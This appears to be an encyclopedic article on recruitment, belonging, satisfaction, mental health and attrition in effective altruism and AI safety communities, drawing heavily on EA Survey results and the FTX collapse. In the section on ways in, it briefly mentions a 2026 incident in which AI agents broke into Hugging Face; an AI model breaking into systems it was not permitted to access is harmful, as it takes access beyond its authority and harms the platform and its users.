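# Joining, belonging and emotional strain in effective altruism and AI safety

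## How effective altruism and AI safety became communities

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and community that tries to find and act on the most effective ways to help others. AI safety refers both to research, policy and advocacy meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm and to the community of people doing that work. Many people belong to both communities. Members often choose their careers, cities and friends with one very large problem in mind, sometimes the possibility that AI will kill everyone within years. Joining, fitting in and leaving can therefore weigh more heavily on them than in an ordinary profession or charity.

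### Where the two came from

Effective altruism grew out of an argument about giving money that the philosopher Peter Singer made in "Famine, Affluence and Morality", which he wrote in 1972, partly in response to a famine in Bangladesh. He pointed out that most people would feel obliged to save a child drowning in a shallow pond even if it ruined their good clothes, and argued that they owe the same to people dying of poverty far away. According to *History of effective altruism*, an article on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, arguments like this inspired the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord to launch Giving What We Can in 2009 with William MacAskill and Bernadette Young. Members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, and 64 people joined in the first year.

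Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who came from finance, had already set up the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007 because they could find little good data on what charities achieve. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd added 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. That same year, 17 people voted on a name for the legal body that would oversee the two Oxford projects and chose "Centre for Effective Altruism". The founders had not meant the term "effective altruism" for the public, but it caught on as the movement's name.

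The AI safety community has different origins. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation that later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, many prominent researchers credit his essays and his Harry Potter fan fiction with drawing them into the field. The rationalist community, as its members call it, formed around his writing and the group blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates this to 2006–2009. A few established academics took up the subject, among them the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but most of their colleagues considered it fringe. In 2017 only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* puts the number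 at over a thousand by 2025.

The two groups were mixing by 2013, when staff from GiveWell, 80,000 Hours and MIRI attended the first EA Summit, a seven-day event in the San Francisco Bay Area. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out the next year and turned many EAs towards AI. At about that time, Open Philanthropy began funding work on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell's partnership with the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

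A change in career advice probably mattered as much for members' daily lives. Early EA had encouraged "earning to give", or taking a high-paying job and donating a large part of the salary. From about 2015 the central organisations played this down, partly because billionaires had brought in plenty of money while people with the right skills remained scarce. A donor can keep an ordinary job and old friends, but someone who follows the newer advice changes employer and often moves city, which replaces most of the people they see in a week.

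### Overlap and separation

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an academic study, concludes that the communities interested in EA, existential risk and longtermism (the view that shaping the far future is a moral priority) have merged into one. Considerable evidence supports this. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, put more than $205 million into AI work between January 2024 and late 2025, according to Transformer, an online publication that gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving also used to fund both EA and AI safety student groups. It then handed the EA groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism and, according to Open Philanthropy's announcement, most of the AI safety groups to an organisation named Kairos.

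Many of those AI safety groups began inside EA groups. Leading AI safety researchers speak at EA conferences and post on LessWrong. In the Bay Area and London, some researchers in EA and rationalist circles live with, date and socialize online with only each other.

*The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay by a long-standing EA, describes movement in the other direction, with a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists now saying only that they work on AI safety. The essay describes a lightly fictionalised retreat of about 25 people, run by a local group that had dropped EA from its name. Three or four attendees were vegetarian or vegan, where the author would once have expected about 70%, and people were polite but puzzled when someone gave a talk on earning to give. The author fears that people will lose the habit of asking which problem matters most, and with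 it regular contact with poverty and animal suffering. Both accounts can be true, because the two communities can still share money, offices and friendships when fewer people call themselves effective altruists.

The name has also become a liability. In September 2026 several Trump administration officials publicly attacked EA, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of its "sanctimonious rhetoric" (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Williams (2026) criticises EA from the opposite side, arguing in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies, where many of its adherents work. Student organisers have been uneasy about the association with EA for some time. In *AI Safety University Organizing*, organisers from 13 university groups disagreed about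 whether to keep a distance from campus EA groups. Some worried about EA's reputation, and that students interested in one cause would stay away because of the other.

The two communities still differ in subject matter. EA also covers malaria nets, cash transfers and farm animals, and a person can spend years in it without thinking much about AI. AI safety now attracts people who have never considered themselves effective altruists.

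### A typical way in

The academic study opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and only later notices how much one community has shaped those choices. The path now has more formal stages, and people who do field-building, the organised effort to bring others into a field, have built a programme for nearly every stage.

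Involvement in effective altruism (EA) or AI safety often starts with a podcast, a video or a friend, and sometimes with a book. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) recalls reading a book about EA and, within months, booking a flight from a diplomatic posting in west Africa to the movement's 2017 conference in California. Recent news also draws people in. Kairos reports that many applicants to its programmes now cite events such as the 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

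Newcomers next take a reading course, online or on campus. The student version typically lasts about seven weeks and often draws on a curriculum from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. Experienced organisers advise printing the readings, doing them in the session and serving dinner, because students skip homework and food keeps them coming. Most of the organisers who compared their methods also favoured admitting fewer than half of applicants and holding some events for members only, so newcomers can be left out from the first organised step.

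The newcomer then attends a conference or a short workshop. Kairos runs workshops for about 30 people at a time and considers them the best way it knows to move someone who already understands the arguments into full-time work. After that, the newcomer applies for a fellowship, a temporary position that is usually paid and mentored and often lasts a few months. Fellowships may focus on technical research, policy or journalism.

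Thousands of people have applied to a single round of one policy fellowship, and jobs are no easier to get. 80,000 Hours describes posts that draw hundreds of applicants, only a small fraction of whom have what the employer wants, and those few tend to receive several offers. An able person can therefore be rejected many times, even though people in the field keep saying that it badly needs more people.

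Those who get through often move to a hub, a city or shared office where many community members live, work and socialise together. The Bay Area is the best known, and London is another. Moving can help them find work. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been vetting applicants for his own team, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger from the internet. Social belonging and employment therefore overlap, since people may meet potential employers at parties.

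The AI Safety Seeding Initiative's *Help us launch AI safety university groups* says that talented students commonly go from vague interest to a full-time job in six to twelve months. But this is a recruiter's description of its successes, and it leaves out the people who stopped at the reading course or after ten applications.

### Why an evening off can become a moral question

Moral demandingness is how much an ethical view requires people to sacrifice their own interests to help others. Ord calculated early on that one charity could cure a person of blindness for about £24. Suppose two friends are about to spend £48 on dinner. The same money would cure two people, and Singer's principle implies that they should donate it, since missing a dinner is a small sacrifice. Next week they face the same choice, and the argument applies again. It stops applying only when further giving would require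 a serious sacrifice, and a well-paid person may be able to give a great deal before then. Ord worked out that on a professor's salary and a student's lifestyle he could cure around 42,000 people in his lifetime by donating roughly £1 million. The argument would change little if a cure were ten times as expensive, since five dinners would still pay for one.

Most people who accept some of this set a limit on what they give. The 10% pledge is one such limit, and givers can keep the rest of their income for themselves. There is no customary limit for time. Existential risk makes this matter more, because it threatens everyone alive and, for longtermists, everyone who might live later. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that if somebody builds a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expects all life on Earth to die soon afterwards. Olvera points out that many people in EA, and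 even in AI safety, do not share that view. But people can feel pressure to do more without thinking catastrophe is likely, since a one-in-twenty chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths.

Short timelines, the belief that AI able to transform or endanger the world will arrive within a few years, add a deadline. The usual advice against overwork, to pace yourself for a forty-year career, is less persuasive to someone who doubts there will be forty years. Rest starts to seem like time taken from the only years that matter. Having a child would also take time from those same years, and would-be parents may wonder whether the child will live to grow up. A six-year doctorate might end after the event it was meant to prepare for. Some people act on this reasoning. Kairos describes participants dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs to get into AI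 safety faster.

None of this follows strictly from the beliefs. Ord could divide his savings by £24, but a researcher cannot say how one more evening of work changes the odds of extinction, and a tired researcher may do worse work the next day. Someone who expects little time and has little influence might sensibly spend that time with family. If the timelines turn out to be wrong, the person who left university still lives with the consequences. The beliefs turn what most people see as only a preference into a moral question, which two colleagues who agree on every forecast can answer very differently.

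### Who answers the surveys

Evidence about how people in these communities are doing comes largely from what they report about themselves, and two errors affect nearly all such reports. One is survivorship bias, which arises when a survey reaches only people who have stayed. In an invented example, 200 people join a community in one year and 120 of them have left five years later, so a survey of current members misses those 120.

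| | People | Glad they joined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed | 80 | 64 | 80% |
| Left | 120 | 30 | 25% |
| Everyone who joined | 200 | 94 | 47% |

A questionnaire sent to the community's mailing list reaches only the people who stayed (the first row), and 80% of them are glad they joined. Among everyone who joined, the figure is under half. If ten of the 16 unhappy stayers leave before the next year's survey, the share who are glad rises by eleven percentage points to 91% (64 of 70), even though nobody has become happier.

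Self-selection is the distortion that arises when people choose whether to answer a survey. If 20 of the 80 who stayed are burned out, the true share is a quarter. A survey with "burnout" in the title might get answers from 15 of those 20, because the subject is on their minds, and from 15 of the other 60. Half of the answers would then come from burned-out people, twice the true share. The survey could also understate burnout, if the most exhausted people never open the link. A reader cannot tell which has happened without some idea of who didn't answer.

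The remedy for survivorship bias is to start from a list of everyone who joined and look for all of them later, including those who no longer open the community's emails. Researchers still have to decide what counts as leaving. Someone who stops calling herself an effective altruist and stays away from the conferences, but works sixty hours a week at an AI safety organisation, has by most measures left effective altruism while being deeply involved in AI safety.

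## What community surveys show about joining and satisfaction

Most data on effective altruists come from the EA Survey, which Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the movement, runs every year or two. The survey includes people in AI safety only if they also have some connection to EA, so it misses the growing number who have none.

### Who answers

The EA Survey first ran in 2014, and the eighth opened in December 2024. In *Please Take the EA Survey 2024*, Sleegers and Moss (2024) invited anyone who broadly identified with effective altruism or had any involvement in the community, "however loosely". The main part took about ten minutes, with some answers carried over from 2022 for people who had agreed to this. One respondent, drawn at random, would win $1,000 to give to charity. The survey drew 2,078 people. About 29% came through an email addressed to them, 18.5% through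 80,000 Hours and 14.6% through Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander that has many rationalist readers.

Effective altruism has no membership list, so nobody can check how closely these 2,078 people resemble everyone else in it. The survey team suspects that less involved people answer less often. The number of respondents fell by about 40% from 2022, when 3,567 people completed the survey. Part of that fall may reflect a smaller community, since engagement with the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, but weaker publicity for the survey could also have reduced responses.

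The 2024 survey seems to be the latest with published results, the last of which came out only in December 2025. The survey team had planned a shorter survey for 2025 and a full one for 2026, but as of February 2026, *Effective Altruism Survey*, an index of EA Forum posts, listed no results from either.

The typical respondent is an employed white man of about 31. Men make up 68.8% of the sample and women 26.3%, and three-quarters of respondents are white. The average age has risen from 27 in 2014 to 32. People tend to join young, at a median age of 24, though newer members were older when they joined than the earliest members were. The share of undergraduates fell from 17.7% in 2020 to 9.4% in 2024, even though much recruitment happens on campuses. Of those who named a university, almost 30% had attended one of the 25 highest-ranked in the world. About 70% of respondents lean left, and 46%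 are vegetarian or vegan. The essayist who expected about 70% of people at a retreat to avoid meat was probably picturing a more committed group than the survey's respondents.

Recent joiners include more women and fewer white people than the early cohorts. Recruitment may have broadened, or women may leave faster than men, which would leave fewer women in the older cohorts. A single survey wave can't distinguish between these explanations.

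Many of the survey's comparisons are between people with different levels of engagement, which respondents rate for themselves on a five-step scale. Someone at the third step follows podcasts or attends a local group, and sometimes thinks about EA principles when choosing a career or charity. Someone at the fourth might go to a conference or organise a meetup, and someone at the fifth might work at an EA organisation. The survey team calls the top two steps high engagement and the other three low. Among highly engaged respondents, 42% say their main way of doing good is full-time work on an important cause, compared with 12% of less engaged respondents, whose most common answer is giving money. Comparing the two groups therefore partly means comparing people who work in the movement with people who have ordinary jobs and donate to it.

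### How people find effective altruism

In 2024, 17.9% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew, 15.8% from 80,000 Hours and 12.7% from a book, article or blog post. Ten years earlier, the rationalist site LessWrong was by far the biggest source, at 39%, but its share has since fallen below 10%. Over the same period 80,000 Hours rose from under 5%, and it introduced almost a quarter of the newest members. Its 15.8% share is partly due to how the survey finds people. Excluding respondents who reached the questionnaire through 80,000 Hours lowers that share to 11.5%, which would put it third.

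The survey team also read 1,196 written answers to see how often people had first heard of effective altruism through the movement's own outreach. In 31.2% of cases the outreach was active, such as an advertisement, a student group, or a prominent member speaking on a podcast. In another 24% it was passive, as when someone searching for career advice finds a page that effective altruists wrote, which brings the total to 55.2%. The rest heard about it in other ways, such as from a friend or a newspaper article. The total probably understates how much recruitment depends on outreach, because it counts only each person's own first introduction. If a student joins after seeing an advertisement and then tells her flatmate, the flatmate is counted as a case without outreach.

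Men and women tend to find EA by different routes. A quarter of women first heard about it from a personal contact, compared with 15% of men. Women are also more likely to have come through 80,000 Hours or a local or university group, while men more often came through podcasts, LessWrong or Astral Codex Ten. Astral Codex Ten introduced 9.9% of the men and 3.4% of the women. Because the sample has many more men, the people it introduced include seven or eight men for every woman. A movement that recruited mainly through such blogs would be even more male than EA is.

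How people found and joined EA also differed by race. Non-white respondents were more likely than white respondents to have first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours (22.4% against 13.4%) or a group (11.6% against 7.5%), while white respondents more often named podcasts and GiveWell. Non-white respondents were also about twice as likely to say that the movement's online courses had helped them get involved (12% against 5.8%). The survey team made dozens of these comparisons, and some of the smaller differences would not be significant under a stricter statistical test.

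Respondents also ticked everything that had been important in getting them involved. They chose 80,000 Hours most often (59.2%), then personal contact with effective altruists (45%), GiveWell (34.2%) and EA groups (30.6%). Personal contact had stayed near 30% from 2014 to 2020, so its importance seems to have grown. Highly engaged respondents also ticked it much more often (60.9%) than less engaged ones (26.5%), a bigger difference than for any other factor. Friends may draw people in, but people who get involved for other reasons also make friends there and may later remember those friends as the cause.

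### Making connections

Respondents were most likely to have made a valuable new connection in the past year at a conference (31.6%), through someone they already knew (30.8%) or in a local group (28.2%). Few made one through websites or newsletters. Men and women gave similar answers, but non-binary people and those who described their gender in their own words were less than half as likely as men to have made a connection through a local group (13% compared with 29.6%).

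In 2024, almost a third of respondents chose "none of these options", up from 19% in 2022 and 12% in 2020. The increase could reflect growing isolation, but the survey team also changed the question after 2020, and the share choosing "other" halved between 2022 and 2024, so some people may have switched from "other" to "none of these options". Such changes are less likely to explain the gap between groups in 2024, when more than half of the less engaged had made no new connection through any of the listed sources, compared with 12.6% of the highly engaged. Part of that gap is built into the engagement scale, which uses attending a conference as an example of considerable engagement.

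An older result, from 2019, suggests that more involved people have far more personal ties in the community. When respondents were asked how many people in the community they could turn to for help, the most common answer was none. But 60.7% of those at the highest level of engagement had more than ten such people, compared with 13.7% one level down and under 2% below that. Someone who reads the newsletters, gives a tenth of their income and attends an occasional meetup may count as an effective altruist for years without having anyone in the movement to turn to for help.

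People who do attend seem mostly comfortable. In 2024, 70% of respondents rated their comfort with bringing a friend to EA spaces above the midpoint of the scale, but only 53% did so for telling others about their own involvement. People may feel easier about the community itself than about its public reputation, though the two questions used scales of different lengths, so the percentages aren't exactly comparable.

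### Satisfaction

Respondents rate their satisfaction with the community from 1 to 10. The average was 7.26 in 2020, 7.16 in 2022 and 7.11 in 2024, when 47% gave a rating of 8 or higher. The published text gives the 2024 average a margin of error from 7.03 to 7.34, which must be a misprint, because the interval should be centred on the average. An upper end of 7.19 fits the number of respondents and the spread of their answers. With that correction, the fall of 0.15 since 2020 is about two and a half times its standard error, which would usually count as statistically significant, although the text describes it as insignificant. The fall is still very small for a four-year period that included a major scandal.

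Differences between groups are larger than the change over time. The table shows satisfaction alongside how likely people thought they were to be involved in three years.

| Respondents in 2024 | Satisfaction (1–10) | Likelihood of staying (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Joined before 2010 | 6.25 | no clear trend by year |
| Joined in 2024 | 7.55 | no clear trend by year |
| Men | 7.24 | 5.58 |
| Everyone else | 6.88 | 5.41 |
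| Highly engaged | 7.33 | 5.71 |
| Less engaged | 6.83 | 5.27 |
| White | 7.13 | 5.53 |
| Non-white | 7.22 | 5.54 |

Satisfaction with the community rises fairly steadily with more recent entry, and newcomers are the most satisfied. This pattern does not depend on the pre-2010 group, which is tiny because the movement barely existed then. Earlier cohorts are less satisfied even though survivorship bias should make them look content. Either people become less satisfied over time, or those who joined early wanted something different from what the community became.

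Men were 0.38 points more satisfied than other respondents in 2022 and 0.37 points more satisfied in 2024, and the gap remains after adjusting for engagement, age and other traits. White and non-white respondents did not differ significantly in either year. The half-point gap between highly engaged and less engaged respondents is real but modest compared with the spread of individual answers. A randomly chosen highly engaged respondent would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen less engaged one about 58% of the time.

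Satisfaction also varies with what people think the movement should work on. Respondents who give a high priority to AI risk or to building the movement are more satisfied than those who rate these low. For global poverty and health, satisfaction is highest among people who give it a middling priority and lower among its strongest supporters. In 2022 the correlation between satisfaction and favouring longtermist causes over present-day ones was 0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. One explanation is that the movement has shifted towards AI and existential risk, which pleases some members more than others. This is likelier than the survey team's suggestion that some people might just give high ratings to everything, because that habit would also raise satisfaction among the strongest supporters of work on poverty.

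The disagreement over causes is limited, since at least half of respondents think each major cause should get significant resources, according to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025). Someone who joined because of an interest in malaria nets can still find many people who support them, even if fewer now work on them.

In the 2020 wave, 540 people described what they personally disliked about effective altruism. They most often mentioned elitism, a lack of diversity and the choice of causes. Another group of comments concerned high standards, and on a closer reading, about three-quarters of these had nothing to do with feeling looked down on. Many of the people who wrote them said that other members did not look down on anyone, but that they felt bad anyway because they found the ethics so demanding or because everyone around them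 seemed so talented. A friendlier welcome would do little to relieve that unease.

Contact with other members can both help and harm. In the 2020 survey, a few factors, including personal contacts and 80,000 Hours, ranked near the top of both the list of what had most helped respondents have an impact and the list of what had harmed their involvement. Many more people chose these factors as a help than as a harm, and 57.5% said that none of the listed factors had harmed their involvement. But highly engaged people were more likely than others to name personal contact as a bad influence, presumably because they had had more of it.

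### Planning to stay

In 2024, 85.9% of respondents thought they would probably still be involved in three years, 9.4% gave it even odds and 4.7% thought it unlikely. The 2022 figures were almost the same (84.1%, 10.9% and 5.1%). Respondents had to assume that the community would still exist in roughly its present form, so they could not report that they expected it to break up or turn into something else.

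The published description of the scale is inconsistent. The options ran from 1, "impossible", to 7, "certain", but in the text 3 means even odds and 4 to 6 mean likely. Nobody chose "impossible", so these categories make sense if the analysts renumbered the remaining six options from 1 to 6. The averages in the table evidently use the original scale, on which even odds would be 4, so an average of about 5.5 is between one and two steps above even odds. The interval for highly engaged respondents is also misprinted as 5.65 to 4.77. The upper end should be 5.77.

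Long-standing members are less satisfied than newcomers but no less likely to expect to stay. A person can be tired of the community and still agree with its aims, or depend on it for a job and most of their friends. Satisfaction is therefore a weak predictor of who will leave. Intention to stay is not much better, because the surveys miss people who have already left.

### Involvement and mental health

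Since 2022, respondents have also reported whether their experiences with the ideas and community of effective altruism had improved or worsened their mental health. In 2024, 36.9% said it had improved, 39.4% said it had stayed about the same, and 14.3% said it had worsened, including about 3% who said it had greatly worsened. The remaining 9.4% did not know. In 2022, 36.8% said it had improved and 16.4% said it had worsened.

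On this evidence, more than twice as many people feel better for their involvement in effective altruism as feel worse, which doesn't fit the idea that it makes most of its members miserable. But one in seven feeling worse is a lot for a movement devoted to doing good, and the survey misses people who left because the movement harmed them. There is also no natural benchmark for the figure. Nobody knows what share of churchgoers, climate activists or junior doctors would say the same about their own involvement, and those groups attract different people.

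Men and other respondents had nearly identical averages. Non-white respondents were less likely than white respondents to report a fall (10.6% against 15.6%). The most interesting difference was by level of engagement.

| Effect on mental health, 2024 | Less engaged | Highly engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered it | 8.9% | 18.3% |
| About the same | 47.5% | 33.5% |
| Raised it | 32.9% | 39.9% |
| Don't know | 10.7% | 8.3% |
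| Average (1 = greatly lowered, 5 = greatly raised) | 3.3 | 3.29 |

Highly engaged people are twice as likely as less engaged people to report harm to their mental health, and they are also more likely to report benefit. In every hundred people, the highly engaged group has about nine more who feel worse and seven more who feel better. Comparing only the averages would miss these differences, because the averages are practically equal. They are equal despite the slightly larger difference in harm because the answers also vary in strength. The arithmetic implies that people who improved greatly outnumber those who declined greatly by a wider margin among the highly engaged.

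The simplest explanation is that the community affects people more when more of their life depends on it. Someone who donates each December and reads a newsletter has little reason to feel much better or worse because of it. If that person moves to a hub, takes a job at an EA organisation and shares a flat with colleagues, they can gain a sense of purpose and close friends, but they can also end up overworked, guilty and renting from a colleague.

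Other processes could produce the same table. People who benefit from the community may get more involved as a result. People it harms may step back and then count as less engaged, which would make the harm among the highly engaged look smaller than it was. Respondents are also judging what caused changes in their own lives. A person who has organised ten years around effective altruism will connect it with a depression that might have come anyway, and with a recovery, while a casual donor would hardly think of it in either case.

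The table compares different people at one moment, so it doesn't show what would happen to any one person who became more involved. If exposure is the main explanation, that person should expect a wider range of outcomes with roughly the same average. The wider range is a greater concern for someone with a history of depression than for someone who could easily get through a bad year.

### The collapse of FTX

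FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the most famous example of earning to give and one of the movement's largest funders. The exchange collapsed over about ten days in early November 2022, and a year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Many effective altruists had publicly admired him, and some had accepted money from him.

The 2022 survey happened to open a week before FTX collapsed, so the survey team could track satisfaction day by day. Satisfaction averaged 7.16 for the whole wave and 6.95 among people who answered after the collapse. Highly engaged people tend to answer early and to be more satisfied, so the average might have fallen even without the scandal. But satisfaction fell at every level of engagement, which makes the FTX collapse by far the best explanation.

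In December 2022, the survey team and the Centre for Effective Altruism added questions about the FTX crisis. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* covers the 1,312 people who answered them. These respondents rated their current satisfaction 0.54 points below what they remembered feeling at the start of November, a drop about as large as the usual gap in satisfaction between highly engaged and less engaged members.

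The crisis mostly damaged trust in people and institutions. Among respondents, 58% said it had given them concerns about the movement's central organisations, 55% about its community and norms, and 48% about the leaders of those organisations. Only 25% had new concerns about the movement's principles or philosophy. Trust in its public figures or leaders had fallen substantially for 31%, and 38% were less likely to associate themselves with EA in public. Respondents were almost evenly split on whether the community should look very different, with 39% wanting this and 42% not.

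About 13% of the same respondents agreed that the crisis had substantially harmed their mental health in the short term, and 4% expected substantial harm in the long term. Highly engaged respondents, who also report more harm from involvement in general, agreed more often. So did people who gave longtermist causes a high priority, though they had fewer concerns about the community and thought better of its response. Rethink Priorities notes that self-selection could have biased these figures in either direction.

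A year later, the survey team ran a smaller survey, which 398 people answered between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024. Average satisfaction had dropped further, from 6.99 just after the collapse to 6.77. Among people the team could match across both surveys, it fell by 0.41 points, but this group was so small that the true fall could be anything from almost nothing to 0.86. Yet respondents believed their satisfaction had risen since the collapse. The matched group remembered their satisfaction just after the collapse as about 6.9, but had rated it about 7.4 at the time.

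Respondents may have misremembered, or they may have been thinking of a later low point, after the details of the fraud had come out. In that case, satisfaction could have reached its lowest point some time in 2023 and then begun to recover. Either way, their memory was off by about half a point, which is as large as the drop that people had recalled in December 2022. The day-to-day ratings from the 2022 survey are better evidence that FTX hurt satisfaction than people's memories of how they used to feel.

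FTX was one of several grievances. In the follow-up, 304 people gave reasons for any low satisfaction, and the analysts sorted the comments by theme and by how important each theme was to the respondent.

| Reason for low satisfaction | Share of the 304 calling it very important |
|---|---|
| How the movement ranks causes | 22% |
| Leadership | 20% |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | 19% |
| Scandals of any kind | 18% |
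| Too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism | 16% |

The categories overlap, and the last is mostly part of the first. When less important mentions are included, diversity was the most common complaint, at 38%. FTX itself was very important to 13%, the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove its chief executive to 4%, and harassment scandals to 3%. Several of these complaints were years older than FTX. The collapse may have had an indirect effect, by making members less willing to assume that their leaders knew best and more willing to voice objections they already had. Of all 398 respondents, 41% agreed that EA had a "vacuum of leadership", and 22% disagreed.

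Over the previous year, 39% of members had become less engaged and 29% had become more engaged. Thirty-one percent had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas, and 15% had stopped promoting it for a time. Few had stopped attending events (5.5%), given up all work on EA projects (4.3%) or stopped donating (2.5%). Many of those who dropped the name were otherwise satisfied, so they probably did it for tactical reasons, because the brand was damaged.

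These figures probably understate the losses because of survivorship bias. As average satisfaction fell between the two surveys, more people gave ratings from 3 to 5, but ratings of 2 did not become more common and ratings of 1 almost disappeared. If the whole community had been growing unhappier, the lowest ratings should have become more common. With only 398 respondents, this pattern could be due to chance, but we would also expect it if the unhappiest members had already left.

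By December 2024 average satisfaction was back up to 7.11. Some of that rise comes from a change in who answered. The 2023 survey recruited through an email to earlier respondents and a post on the EA Forum, and people who came through the post and other links were less satisfied than those who came through the email. The post, Rethink Priorities' *Announcing surveys on community health causes and harassment*, also recruited for a separate survey on harassment, which may have attracted people with complaints. Real recovery probably contributed to the rise too, as did departures and the arrival of satisfied newcomers.

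The next survey will be just as hard to interpret. The Centre for Effective Altruism reports that participation in its programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025. People in their first year give the highest satisfaction ratings, so an influx on that scale could raise the average even if nobody who was involved during the FTX crisis has become more satisfied.

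## Records of who stays and who leaves

Most respondents to the 2024 EA Survey expected to still be involved three years later. Researchers can measure how many people actually leave by following up old lists of members and calculating a drop-out rate, the share who stop taking part in the community and its work within a given period. Over two years, estimates for effective altruism range from nobody leaving to 84% disappearing. The lists covered very different people, but much of the gap comes from how researchers defined leaving and how hard they searched for the people listed.

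### Three answers in one analysis

In *EA Survey 2018*, Wildeford used three methods to estimate the share of people who stay in effective altruism for four or five years, and got 60%, 16% and 74%.

The 60% comes from comparing headcounts. About 1,500 people answered the first EA Survey in 2014. In the 2018 survey, 885 people said they had joined in 2014 or earlier. If those 885 are what remained of the 1,500, then 59% stayed over four years. The fourth root of 0.59 is 0.876, so about 12% left each year.

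But the 885 need not all be among the 1,500, because some people who had joined by 2014 skipped that year's survey and answered a later one. The method gives the right answer only if both surveys had the same response rate among people who had joined by 2014 and were still involved. Suppose there were 3,000 effective altruists in 2014 and half of them answered. If half of those who remained answered the 2018 survey, 1,770 remained (59%). If 60% answered, 1,475 remained (49%), and if 40% answered, about 2,210 remained (74%). Wildeford thought the method makes retention look too high, but it could just as easily make retention look too low, since people tire of filling in the same questionnaire.

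Wildeford got the 16% figure by matching email addresses. Of the people who gave an address in 2015, 16% used the same one in the 2017 survey and 15% in the 2018 survey. Wildeford describes this as retention after four to five years, but the surveys were only two and three years apart. A small core probably answers every survey from the same address, while everyone else changes address, leaves the box empty or skips a year. That is much more likely than 84% of people leaving within two years and hardly anyone leaving in the third. Even between 2017 and 2018, only 27% of addresses reappeared.

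The 74% comes from Giving What We Can, whose records for 2014 showed 1.7% of members leaving each year and another 4.7% "going silent", or not replying for two years. The organisation put the total who stopped giving at 5.8% a year. If 94.2% stay each year, 74% are left after five years. This assumes that one year's losses repeat for five years, and Wildeford suspects that it overstates retention. Members of Giving What We Can are also an unusual sample, because keeping the pledge takes a lot of money and almost no time. Remaining a member also doesn't guarantee that someone gives. Among members who answered the 2018 survey, perhaps 73% were keeping the pledge, with a plausible range from 45% to 88%.

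The headcount figure is the best of the three for the broad population that answers surveys. That population includes many people only loosely connected to the movement, so the figure is weak evidence about people who have built a career on it.

### Following people by name

In 2020, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours went back to several older lists of people he or others knew. He counted someone as a drop-out only if they had stopped both engaging with the community and doing work it considers high-impact. The table shows what happened to each group.

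| Group | People | Years followed | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors giving about half their income | 16 | 5 | about 2 |
| Donors giving about 10% | 22 | 5 | 14 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism's 2011 team | 17 | 9 | 3 |
| Everyone at a 2014 weekend retreat | 69 | 6 | about 10 |
| Speakers at that retreat | 24 | 6 | 1 |
| Staff at that retreat | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| People who made major career changes | about 27 | about 2 | 0 |

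The donors were acquaintances of Joey Savoie, a long-standing member of the movement. Of the 16 who gave about half their income, seven (44%) no longer did so five years later, but about three-quarters of those seven had moved down to giving around 10%. Only about two (12.5%) had stopped altogether. The drop-out rate among the 10% donors was much higher, at 64%, partly because someone who gives half their income can cut back drastically and still count as involved, whereas the 10% donors had no lower level to move to.

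An anonymous commenter who knew the 2011 team estimated that four of its 17 members had left after six and a half years, while Todd counted three after nine. Unless somebody came back in between, the two must have judged at least one person differently, and one person changes the share who left by about six percentage points. Todd's team also checked the early staff of another organisation and found a similar loss, about 14% over six years.

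The retreat provides the largest sample. Todd's colleagues classified the 69 attendees from their own knowledge, checking their organisation's records when unsure. Anyone doing at least as much as keeping a 10% pledge counted as still involved, so a full-time employee who returned to an ordinary job and donated 10% would not count as having dropped out. About 14% had dropped out, including one of the 24 speakers and 20% of the other attendees. Twenty of the speakers were working at EA organisations. With only 24 speakers, their true dropout rate could be as high as one in five.

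80,000 Hours chose the last group because they had recently made an unusually large career change on its advice. Few people leave within two years of doing that, so it is unsurprising that none of this group did.

Todd believes that social integration, meaning having friends or colleagues in the movement, is the best predictor of staying. The retreat is consistent with this, since the speakers and staff were well connected and stayed. But they were also more committed than the other attendees, and many of them drew a salary from the movement. Savoie's half-income donors offer a rough way to separate commitment from social ties, because he grouped them by dedication and not by how many effective altruists they knew. They dropped out at about 2.6% a year and the 2011 team at about 2.1%, but two departures in one group and three in the other are too few to tell the rates apart. The samples show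 that very involved people seldom leave, but not whether friendship, conviction or a salary keeps them.

People can also leave without being disillusioned. Students graduate, people move to towns without a local group, and new parents no longer have free evenings. Some effective altruists had earlier drifted out of the organised atheist movement once they found something they cared about more.

### A whole career

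Todd used these samples to guess what share of people become less involved over five years. His guesses were 10% for the roughly 500 most engaged and best connected people, 20% for the top 2,000 or so, 30% for keen people with few social ties, and 40% for pledgers who do little else. These figures include people who only cut back, although others have since used them as drop-out rates.

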